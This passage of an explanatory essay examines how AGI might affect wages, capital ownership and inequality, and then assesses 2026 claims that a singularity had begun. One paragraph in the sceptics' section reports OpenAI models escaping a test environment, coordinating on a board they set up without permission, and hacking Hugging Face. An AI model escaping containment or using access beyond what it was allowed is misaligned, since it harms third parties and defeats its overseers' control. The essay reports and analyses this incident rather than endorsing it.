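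| Bout of automation | Machines quickly take over many tasks, but a long tail of harder ones remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year nine |

In the two AGI scenarios, growth rises to 18 per cent a year, but the parameters imply that the wage falls by nearly two-thirds, from about 1.4 to 0.5, and stays there while output keeps growing.

The most important assumption is about whether human tasks have a maximum difficulty. The reason Korinek and Suh give for a maximum is that the brain's computing capacity is finite. If there is a maximum, wages must collapse once machines reach it, however much people save. If there isn't, the outcome depends on how quickly the supply of hard tasks runs down. The fourth scenario shows that wages can collapse without full automation, and that the collapse need not be permanent.

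Better technology could also raise wages again. After the collapse, a worker earns what a machine produces, so wages grow if automated research makes machines more productive. Whether that happens depends on whether automated research speeds up technology in general. In an extension of the model where it does, wages and output both become infinite at a finite date.

The averages hide differences among workers. In another extension of the model, people differ in the hardest task they can do. Once machines can do harder tasks than a worker can, that worker earns no more than a machine. The shrinking group of people who can still do harder tasks than machines earns more and more. Workers with expensive training lose more than workers without it when machines overtake them.

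### Wages tied to the cost of computing

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Restrepo, an economist at Yale who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, asks what people would earn in the late stages of the same future. He assumes that AI can eventually do all work with a finite amount of computing, and that the supply of computing grows without limit.

His answer depends on distinguishing two kinds of work. *Bottleneck* work, such as producing energy or food, has to expand for the economy to keep growing, while *supplementary* work, perhaps including crafts, hospitality and writing economics papers, does not. Machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, because the economy cannot keep growing if the output of essential work is limited by a fixed number of people. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves.

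A worker is then worth as much as the computing power needed to replace them. Suppose copying a nurse's work requires computing power that could otherwise produce $40,000 worth of goods a year. Employing the nurse frees that computing power, so a competitive employer pays up to $40,000. If the world's computing power doubles, output doubles, but the nurse's wage stays the same. Supplementary work pays less than the cost of the computing power needed to replace it, since otherwise firms would automate it.

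In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income approaches zero as computing capacity grows. He cites estimates of 10^21 calculations per second for all of today's computers and 10^15 to 10^18 for a human brain. On those figures, eight billion brains have between 8,000 and eight million times the capacity of all computers. Computing capacity would have to double 13 to 23 times to match them, and labour could then receive at most half of income. If capacity reached 10^54 calculations per second, the highest long-run estimate he cites, labour's share would be negligible.

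Fortune (2026) reported that Restrepo argues most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough, but the paper presents this only as an "intriguing possibility" for much of today's work.

Restrepo also proves that total wages can't end up lower than they were before AGI. If they did, some workers could set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. This is compatible with Korinek and Suh's result because Restrepo's proof starts from an economy with no computers or other capital. Workers without capital earn 1 in the first table, and they earn 1 again at the end. The wage of 4.7 in between depends on machines that complement workers, and the owners would have no reason to send those machines to the zone once machines could do every job. The proof therefore gives little reassurance to people whose present wages depend on a lot of equipment.

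Wages on the way to this end point depend on whether computing or algorithms limit automation. If computing is scarce, firms automate a task only when they have enough computing to make it worthwhile, and total wages rise smoothly. If firms have plenty of computing but are waiting for better algorithms, each breakthrough can suddenly cut some workers' pay, while people in tasks that AI cannot yet do earn large temporary premiums. Restrepo thinks the real transition could combine the two.

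### Who owns the machines

If nearly all income goes to capital, people's incomes depend on what they own. In his 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to become more concentrated because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) think he was wrong about the past, but that his argument will probably hold in the future.

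Trammell and Patel's argument again depends on whether capital complements labour. The owner of a desert's only well can charge a great deal for water, but if every well owner digs more wells, the price falls so far that their combined income shrinks. Capital has followed this pattern because a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. As the rich accumulated more capital, returns fell and wages rose. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong evidence, at least for the United States, that capital does not easily replace labour. Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, also puts most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between the two well below 1.

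If robots can use tools in place of workers, returns on capital no longer fall much as it accumulates, and its owners receive nearly all income. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything.

| What it measures | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| American incomes before redistribution | 0.42 |
| Incomes in South Africa in 2014, the most unequal on record | 0.63 |
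| American wealth | 0.75 |
| American holdings of publicly traded shares | Over 0.9 |

If all kinds of wealth became equally productive, American income inequality would rise to about the present level of wealth inequality. Trammell and Patel expect it to rise further, because poorer households hold most of their wealth in their homes, which would be of little use in robot factories. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth, and 42 per cent own no shares.

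Inequality would then keep rising if some people saved more or earned higher returns than others. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes, and one reinvests 60 per cent of its capital income while the other reinvests 50 per cent. After a century, the first family's fortune would be 1.6 times the second's at a return of 5 per cent, and six times at a return of 20 per cent. Large investors may also earn more because they have access to private companies, whose share of American corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent.

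In recent decades, poor countries have grown faster than rich ones by importing equipment that makes their plentiful labour more productive. If machines no longer required that labour, poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, and relative incomes would stay roughly proportional to the capital each country started with. Countries with useful natural resources might still catch up.

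Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, finds it contradictory to assume both all-powerful AI and stable property law, according to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*. He considers an AI catastrophe more likely than a world where a few families own everything. Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, complains more generally that economic arguments about AI often rest on unstated and sometimes absurd assumptions. Thompson's objection is a good one against a forecast covering centuries, but it is weaker against the first step of the argument, because today's distribution of shares would matter a great deal even if property law lasted only a few decades.

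Thompson also points out that when machines replaced farm workers, people found new work that others valued. Trammell and Patel would agree that labour's share of income could even rise if some important products still needed human workers, but they disagree with Thompson about what happens when none do.

### Whose saving pays for automation

Trammell and Patel assume that someone will finance the machines. Edhan and Hellman ask who would do so in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (6 October 2026). Part of today's investment comes from workers' savings, so automation that cuts wages quickly could undermine its own funding.

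They define *automation breakaway* as the point where savings from the income earned by capital and "artificial labour" cover all the investment that further automation requires. Artificial labour is AI that does a worker's job but that people can own, copy and invest in like a machine.

Suppose output is 100. Workers earn 50 and save 10 per cent of it, or 5, while owners of machines and artificial labour earn 50 and save 30 per cent, or 15. If automation needs investment of 18 a year, it still depends on workers' savings. If AI then takes over tasks worth 10 of the workers' income, owners earn 60 and save 18, which is enough even though output has not grown. Automation could even reduce output slightly and still bring breakaway closer, because it moves income to people who invest more of it.

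Breakaway doesn't have to make workers poorer. In the model, where capital receives a third of income, adding more artificial labour raises total wages if it doesn't replace people too easily, meaning that the elasticity of substitution between human and artificial labour is below 3. This result applies only when artificial labour is added to tasks it already does, and people lose work when it takes over new ones.

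Jobs would also disappear later than tasks. If a job consists of ten essential tasks and machines can do 90 per cent of all tasks, chosen at random, 65 per cent of such jobs still need a person for at least one task. When machines can do 99 per cent of tasks, fewer than 10 per cent of these jobs still need a person. Average pay in the remaining jobs can hold steady or rise even as total wages fall to zero, so statistics on workers' pay could look healthy throughout.

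Edhan and Hellman assume a fixed saving rate for each kind of income. In an older model, from *Robots Are Us* (2015), Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues find that, under some conditions, smart machines leave everyone worse off in the long run.

This happens because people in the model save part of their wages when they are young and spend everything when they are old. Suppose the young earn 60 out of an output of 100 and save a third, leaving the next generation 20 of capital. New machines raise output to 108 but cut the young people's wages to 54. They save 18, so the next generation starts with 10 per cent less capital. The old, who own the machines, receive 54 instead of 40 but spend it all. In this example, total saving would not fall if the owners also saved at least a seventh of their income.

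The paper's abstract says that smart machines "undermine their customer base", but the shortage is of the capital that later workers need, not of customers in the ordinary sense, because all output is still somebody's income. This cannot happen in the same way in Korinek and Suh's model, where a single household lives for ever and saves from every kind of income.

In *Robots*, a companion paper, Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda likewise find that better robots are more likely to harm young workers and later generations when the saving rate is low. In some versions of their model, small improvements in robots make people poorer in the long run, while large ones make them richer.

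The assumption that owners save nothing for their heirs is hard to reconcile with the evidence that the rich save more than the poor. That evidence makes a long-run concentration of wealth look more likely than a long-run fall in output. Saving by the rich would keep the economy growing, but it would not make workers any richer.

### What would stay scarce

In one version of their business-as-usual scenario, Korinek and Suh add a resource that machines can't make more of, such as land or minerals, and give it 10 per cent of income. Wages then peak after about ten years, and after 25 years a worker earns no more than a machine, even though some tasks are never automated. The fixed resource makes each additional machine less useful, so people eventually add them too slowly to keep labour scarce.

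Wages eventually settle at the lowest return for which people will maintain their machines. With the main simulation's parameters, that return is 0.14, about a tenth of the starting wage. Restrepo's guarantee fails here as well, since workers in a zone without AGI would have to outbid the machines' owners for land. He answers that AI might expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and the income from such resources would still rise combined. A rise in this total would help landowners, but not people who own only their labour.

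Computer chips are different because factories can produce more of them. They may be very scarce at first and earn high returns, but Korinek and Suh expect those returns to fall eventually to the level of other capital as supply grows.

Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, thinks people themselves might remain scarce. On a podcast with Patel in 2026, he described a "relational sector" of goods and services, such as ballet, that are valuable partly because a person provides them. If machines make everything else cheap, people may spend much of their money in this sector.

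Patel objected that this sector would shrink as a share of the economy. People who earn money from human services spend some of it on machine-made goods, whereas a robot factory never buys a coffee from a human barista. But the factory's owners might. If machines make everything except these services,

labour's share of income = share of consumption spent on human services × (1 − share of output invested)

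Suppose people spend half their consumption budget on human services. Labour's share is then 40 per cent if the economy invests a fifth of its output, and 22 per cent if it invests 56 per cent, as in Korinek and Suh's long run. So Patel is right that a machine economy reinvesting most of its output would reduce labour's share, but the share doesn't have to approach zero. It would do so only if people lost interest in human services as they got richer, or if most of the income went to machines rather than people.

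As an example of a failed forecast, Imas cites the economist David Ricardo's worry in the early nineteenth century that machines would leave workers unemployed. Most of the jobs Ricardo knew have disappeared, but the share of Americans of prime working age with a job is near its record high. As goods became cheaper, people spent the savings on new services. Trammell doubts this is much of a precedent. In a sense, he said, nothing has yet been completely automated, because people still work somewhere in the supply chain of every product, including the machines.

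Restrepo also doubts that people will keep insisting on human workers. He asks whether anybody would still insist on a human therapist if an AI system equalled the best in the world, knew its patient perfectly and never got tired. His model assumes that enough computing can make up for any disadvantage of not being human. He and Imas differ mainly on this assumption. If customers specifically want a person, no amount of computing will replace one, and the cap on wages disappears.

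Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that society reserves for people, such as priest and judge. With enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing even after machines could do everything. But the arrangement might not last, because it would be hard to defend refusing an AI judge that was demonstrably fairer than a human one, and a robot priest might be impossible to tell from a human.

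How much people will spend on human services depends on their preferences, and Imas admits that economists have hardly any data on them. He has called for a "Manhattan Project for data" on what people buy as prices fall and on which jobs appear and disappear.

### Remedies and their conditions

A government could protect wages by slowing automation. In Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario, the policy that maximises wage growth starts to hold back automation in about year 14, and wages then grow exponentially instead of collapsing. The policy reduces output only slightly at first, but the economy eventually forgoes almost all the output it could have had. The government would have to know which tasks could be automated next and stop firms from automating them, and other countries would gain by not doing the same.

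Trammell and Patel conclude that, unless the rich become extraordinarily generous, only a highly progressive tax on capital or its income can prevent extreme inequality. The tax would have to be global because owners could otherwise move their capital to a country without it. In the example of the two families, if the return is 20 per cent, taxing a sixth of the higher saver's income would make both fortunes grow at 10 per cent. That would only stop the gap from widening, and narrowing it would require a higher rate.

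The timing of such a tax also matters. While some tasks still need people, more machines raise wages, so a tax that discourages saving could make workers poorer. Once machines can do every task, wages no longer depend on how many machines there are, and this objection mostly disappears. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which reviews Korinek and Suh's scenarios, concludes that policy has to be able to adapt because the scenarios differ so much.

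Restrepo suggests paying everyone a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing its returns. O'Neill and colleagues also propose a basic income, along with a wealth tax, in an economy that no longer aims for growth. Altman has proposed a different form of shared ownership. Shared ownership would have to be renewed or protected from sale, because if everyone received equal shares once and could do as they liked with them, differences in saving would make fortunes diverge again.

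*Robots Are Us* warns against crude versions of these policies. Benzell and colleagues find that transfers matched to people's skills and generation can stop smart machines from impoverishing later generations, but that forcing companies to make their software open source can make matters worse. In their model, a transfer has to reach people who will save part of it, because money that goes to the old adds nothing to the next generation's capital.

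Very fast growth would make transfers easy to afford. If output grew by 18 per cent a year with a constant population, 1 per cent of it would be enough after 28 years to pay everyone today's average income. It would be harder to get the owners to agree to pay, or to ensure that a government could make them. Workers can strike today because the economy depends on their work. Restrepo observes that today's economy would collapse if half of us stopped working, but that in his AGI economy "we would not be missed". After Edhan and Hellman's breakaway, investors could also manage without workers' savings, so a system of transfers would probably be easier to establish before that point.

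## Whether a singularity has already begun

A government that wants to set up such transfers in time needs to know whether the break has already begun. In 2026, several heads of AI companies said that a singularity had begun or was close, but they rarely explained which kind they meant.

### What Musk, Hassabis and Altman said

Musk was the first of them to make the claim in 2026. Early that year, he called it "the year of the Singularity" and announced that "we have entered the Singularity". Electrek (2026) reported these remarks alongside his record of missed dates. In 2024 he had predicted AGI by 2025, and when it didn't come he moved the date to 2026.

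Musk came closest to defining the singularity on the Moonshots podcast, where he called it "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon", LaPresse (2026) reported on 7 January. The news agency paraphrased him as saying that it is the irreversible moment when AI accelerates exponentially and surpasses human intelligence. Musk's comparison emphasises that irreversibility, while Vinge compared the singularity to a black hole because nobody can see past it. A month later, Musk described Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents talk to one another, as the beginning of the singularity (Ma, 2026, *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*).

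In May, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis said that humanity was standing at the "foothills of the singularity", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. The phrase suggests that most of the change is still to come. Știrile ProTV's *Sam Altman, CEO OpenAI* reports that Hassabis also estimated AI could have 100 times the impact of the Industrial Revolution. He can hardly have meant its effect on the growth rate, because industry sped up growth about 60-fold by Hanson's count, and a speedup 100 times as large would make the economy double about once a day.

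Altman made the statement on the podcast *Relentless*, in an episode that Morse's *Sam Altman* (2026) dates to 25 July. "We're now, like, in the singularity," he said, adding that he had been waiting for this his whole life. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explains the word as a threshold at which AI can improve itself, but Altman does not say this in the remarks it quotes. According to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, he said that AI had been advancing along an exponential curve with no single tipping point.

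Accounts differ on whether Musk or Altman spoke first in the summer. The Week puts a post by Musk "a few weeks before" Altman's podcast, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accused Altman of "simply aping Elon". But on 6 August, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) dated Musk's statement "We are in the Singularity" to the previous week, after the podcast. Musk may have posted twice, though The Week gives neither the date nor the wording of the earlier post. Going by dated reports, Musk spoke in January, Altman on 25 July and Musk again about a week later.

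On 31 August, Musk predicted that AI would be able to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027 (Raj, 2026, *AI will reach superhuman ability across digital tasks by 2027*). So Musk thought the singularity had begun at least a year before machines would meet Good's definition of ultraintelligence.

### The sceptics' replies

Days before the podcast came out, OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The timing made the attack look like evidence for Altman's claim. An expert disputed this in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), and others soon did the same.

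In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, blamed incompetence, saying that OpenAI had not properly isolated its test although such isolation is routine. He and his colleagues, for example, had designed a system that lets Britain's National Health Service work safely on confidential data. He dismissed the attack as "script kiddie automation", meaning the work of novices running other people's tools. This seems too dismissive. By OpenAI's account, which Raj summarises, the models found and exploited a previously unknown flaw. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages on a board they had set up without permission, and around 700 of them joined the attack. Still, the attack is evidence of skill at hacking, not of the skill at designing AI that an intelligence explosion requires.

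Crowcroft accepted that self-improving AI is "slowly arriving", but said that people have used tools to make better tools since the age of flint. This precedent shows that such feedback need not lead to an explosion. But the feedback may not stay weak, and in the economists' equations its strength determines whether an explosion occurs.

Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined the word, which is nearly right, though Musk's point of no return is a partial exception. Marcus also argued that people can still switch AI off and that greed is the main reason they don't. If so, the world has not technically passed a point of no return, but it could still pass one in practice if nobody with the power to switch AI off is willing to. Marcus takes the singularity to mean a step beyond AGI. He and the researcher Miles Brundage have listed ten tasks that an AGI should do as well as the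 best human experts, including writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, drafting legal briefs without inventing cases and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. Marcus also points to employers who boast of replacing staff with AI and then quietly rehire people.

Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed talk of the singularity and of conscious AI as speculative and "made up". The two subjects are separate, since neither an intelligence explosion nor a jump in economic growth requires a conscious machine.

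Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, reject the question of whether AI has become more intelligent than people. They argue there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing", because AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. They say people see a mind in these systems mainly because the systems talk like us. This is a strong objection to Musk's version, which depends on a moment when machines overtake people in general. It is weaker against the version of Chalmers's argument that requires only one self-improving ability, such as programming.

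Nick Bostrom took the comparison with a black hole more literally. Someone who falls into a black hole can cross the event horizon without noticing any change, yet be cut off from the rest of the universe forever. If a singularity is like this, people might enter one without noticing, so neither the fact that life feels normal nor Altman's feeling that he has entered one is evidence of whether it has begun. Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of self-improvement. He compared today's systems, which do not keep learning as they work, to a brilliant recruit who is always on their first day in the job.

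### The Riemann hypothesis and the claims of November

Better evidence of machine intelligence came in the autumn. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had tried to prove since 1859. He had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. The next day, two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they used several independent checking programs.

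On 22 November, Musk wrote, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity" (quoted in Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*). He was replying to a comment about the proof, but El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he named no model and presented no specific evidence.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered that this was a strange kind of superintelligence. In a post reproduced in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), he wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, while no car can yet drive itself everywhere, despite billions of hours of training data. His objection matters most for the economic senses of the word, because much of the economy is physical work. Good's definition covers only intellectual activities,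 so a machine might meet it without being able to drive.

Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, agreed with Musk that the proof marked the start of something new. But he spoke of self-improvement as still to come, predicting in Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* that models "are clearly going to be" intelligent enough to automate all AI research. In October, Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, had estimated that superintelligence was a year to 18 months away.

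People still played an important part in the proof. Alpöge directed the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of the mathematics. In December, International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that no journal had yet published a complete human-readable account, and that the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize.

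The other results of that month are less certain. A Stanford physicist wrote an 83-page proposal for a quantum theory of gravity with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which VentureBeat describes as unverified and contested. The physicist Nathaniel Craig called another result, on how to define the standard model of particle physics on a grid, "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice". Anthropic released a computer-checked proof about the difficulty of certain calculations, but only AI systems had judged whether the formal statement matched the informal one. Computers certified the Riemann proof in a day because they can check mathematics without an experiment. A theory of gravity needs experiments, so the pace of mathematics in November is a poor guide to the pace of science in general.

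### Why a steep curve is not enough

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, thinks people could identify a singularity only in hindsight. He told Live Science that the sense of standing at a critical point is "just a property of wherever you are on an exponential curve". Kelly made the same objection to Kurzweil's graphs.

Shrinking doubling times distinguish an explosion from steady growth, but they are hard to detect early on. In the example based on Chan and colleagues' figures, software quality reaches eight times its starting level after ten and a half months, compared with five times under a constant doubling time of 4.5 months. Published estimates of the growth in software efficiency differ by much more than this, so an observer with only public data could be unable to tell an explosion from steady growth for most of its first year.

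A curve of AI progress can also get steeper because people invest more in AI. If companies double their spending on chips and staff ever faster, AI may improve ever faster without contributing to its own improvement. Researchers would have to separate the effect of this spending from AI's own contribution to identify a self-sustaining acceleration.

Test scores are also an imperfect measure of progress. The ARC-AGI test requires AI systems to work out new skills from puzzles they have not seen before. The best system scored 30.2 per cent on 24 July, while people generally score close to 100. On 3 September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The same model scored 99.9 per cent that day with supporting software that used OpenAI's features for managing long tasks. Changing the software around the model therefore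 raised the score more than six weeks of progress had. Scores also have to level off near 100 per cent, even if the systems are improving faster than ever.

The Epoch Capabilities Index partly avoids this ceiling by combining many tests. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the 16-point gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8 is equivalent to making algorithms about 12 times as efficient. That is a large improvement, but a single interval cannot show whether progress is speeding up. METR's time horizon has a different limit. To measure a horizon of several weeks, METR would need many tasks that take skilled people several weeks, and such tasks are expensive to create and time.

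### Each sense against the record

| Sense | Status in late 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Limit to prediction | Untestable so far | AI does not yet surpass people in most fields |
| Intelligence explosion | Not met on public evidence | People still direct AI research |
| Accelerating change | Untestable for technology in general | Nobody has a common unit of progress |
| Jump to a faster growth mode | Not met | World product still takes about 20 years to double |
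| Infinite or ever-accelerating output | Not met | No doubling has come early |

If the world had passed a limit to prediction, people should be unable to forecast what comes next. Yet the executives who say it has passed one keep making dated forecasts, and some of these have come true. In a June 2025 essay, Altman wrote that humanity was already "past the event horizon" and predicted that AI would produce novel insights in 2026. The Riemann proof fits that prediction well. Some forecasters have had to change their minds. VentureBeat reports that Shane Legg, another co-founder of Google DeepMind, moved his forecast forward in November after nearly two decades. But an expert who revises one date is still using a method that mostly works.

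Of the events called a singularity, an intelligence explosion is the one that the evidence comes closest to showing has begun. AI led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development in August, and companies use each model to help build the next. However, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that this feedback had on average been too weak to sustain itself, though they could not rule out that it is strong enough in the newest systems. The laboratories might know before anyone else whether an explosion has begun, because they can see how quickly their algorithms improve for a given amount of staff and computing power. November's results do not show whether one has begun, since a model can be excellent at number theory without speeding up development of the next one.

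AI and mathematics clearly advanced very fast in 2026, but a singularity in the sense of accelerating change involves many fields over decades, and one remarkable year in a few fields is not enough to test whether that is happening. Robotics has improved much less, if LeCun is right, and productivity statistics show no sign of a general acceleration. Someone who counts only computing and AI could reasonably say that a singularity in this sense has begun, but by that standard it began long before 2026.

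The economic senses of the term are easier to check. World product grew by roughly a fifth between 2019 and 2025, or about 3 per cent a year. In July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated US output and productivity growth as neutral. Even rough statistics are enough to rule out a jump of the size Hanson describes. If the world economy had begun to double every three months when Musk made his January statement, it would have grown more than tenfold by the time he welcomed people to the singularity in November.

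Ever-accelerating output would take longer to confirm. Even if world growth had jumped to 30 per cent in January 2026, output would not double until the summer of 2028. Economists would then have to wait for at least one more doubling to see whether it was faster than the first.
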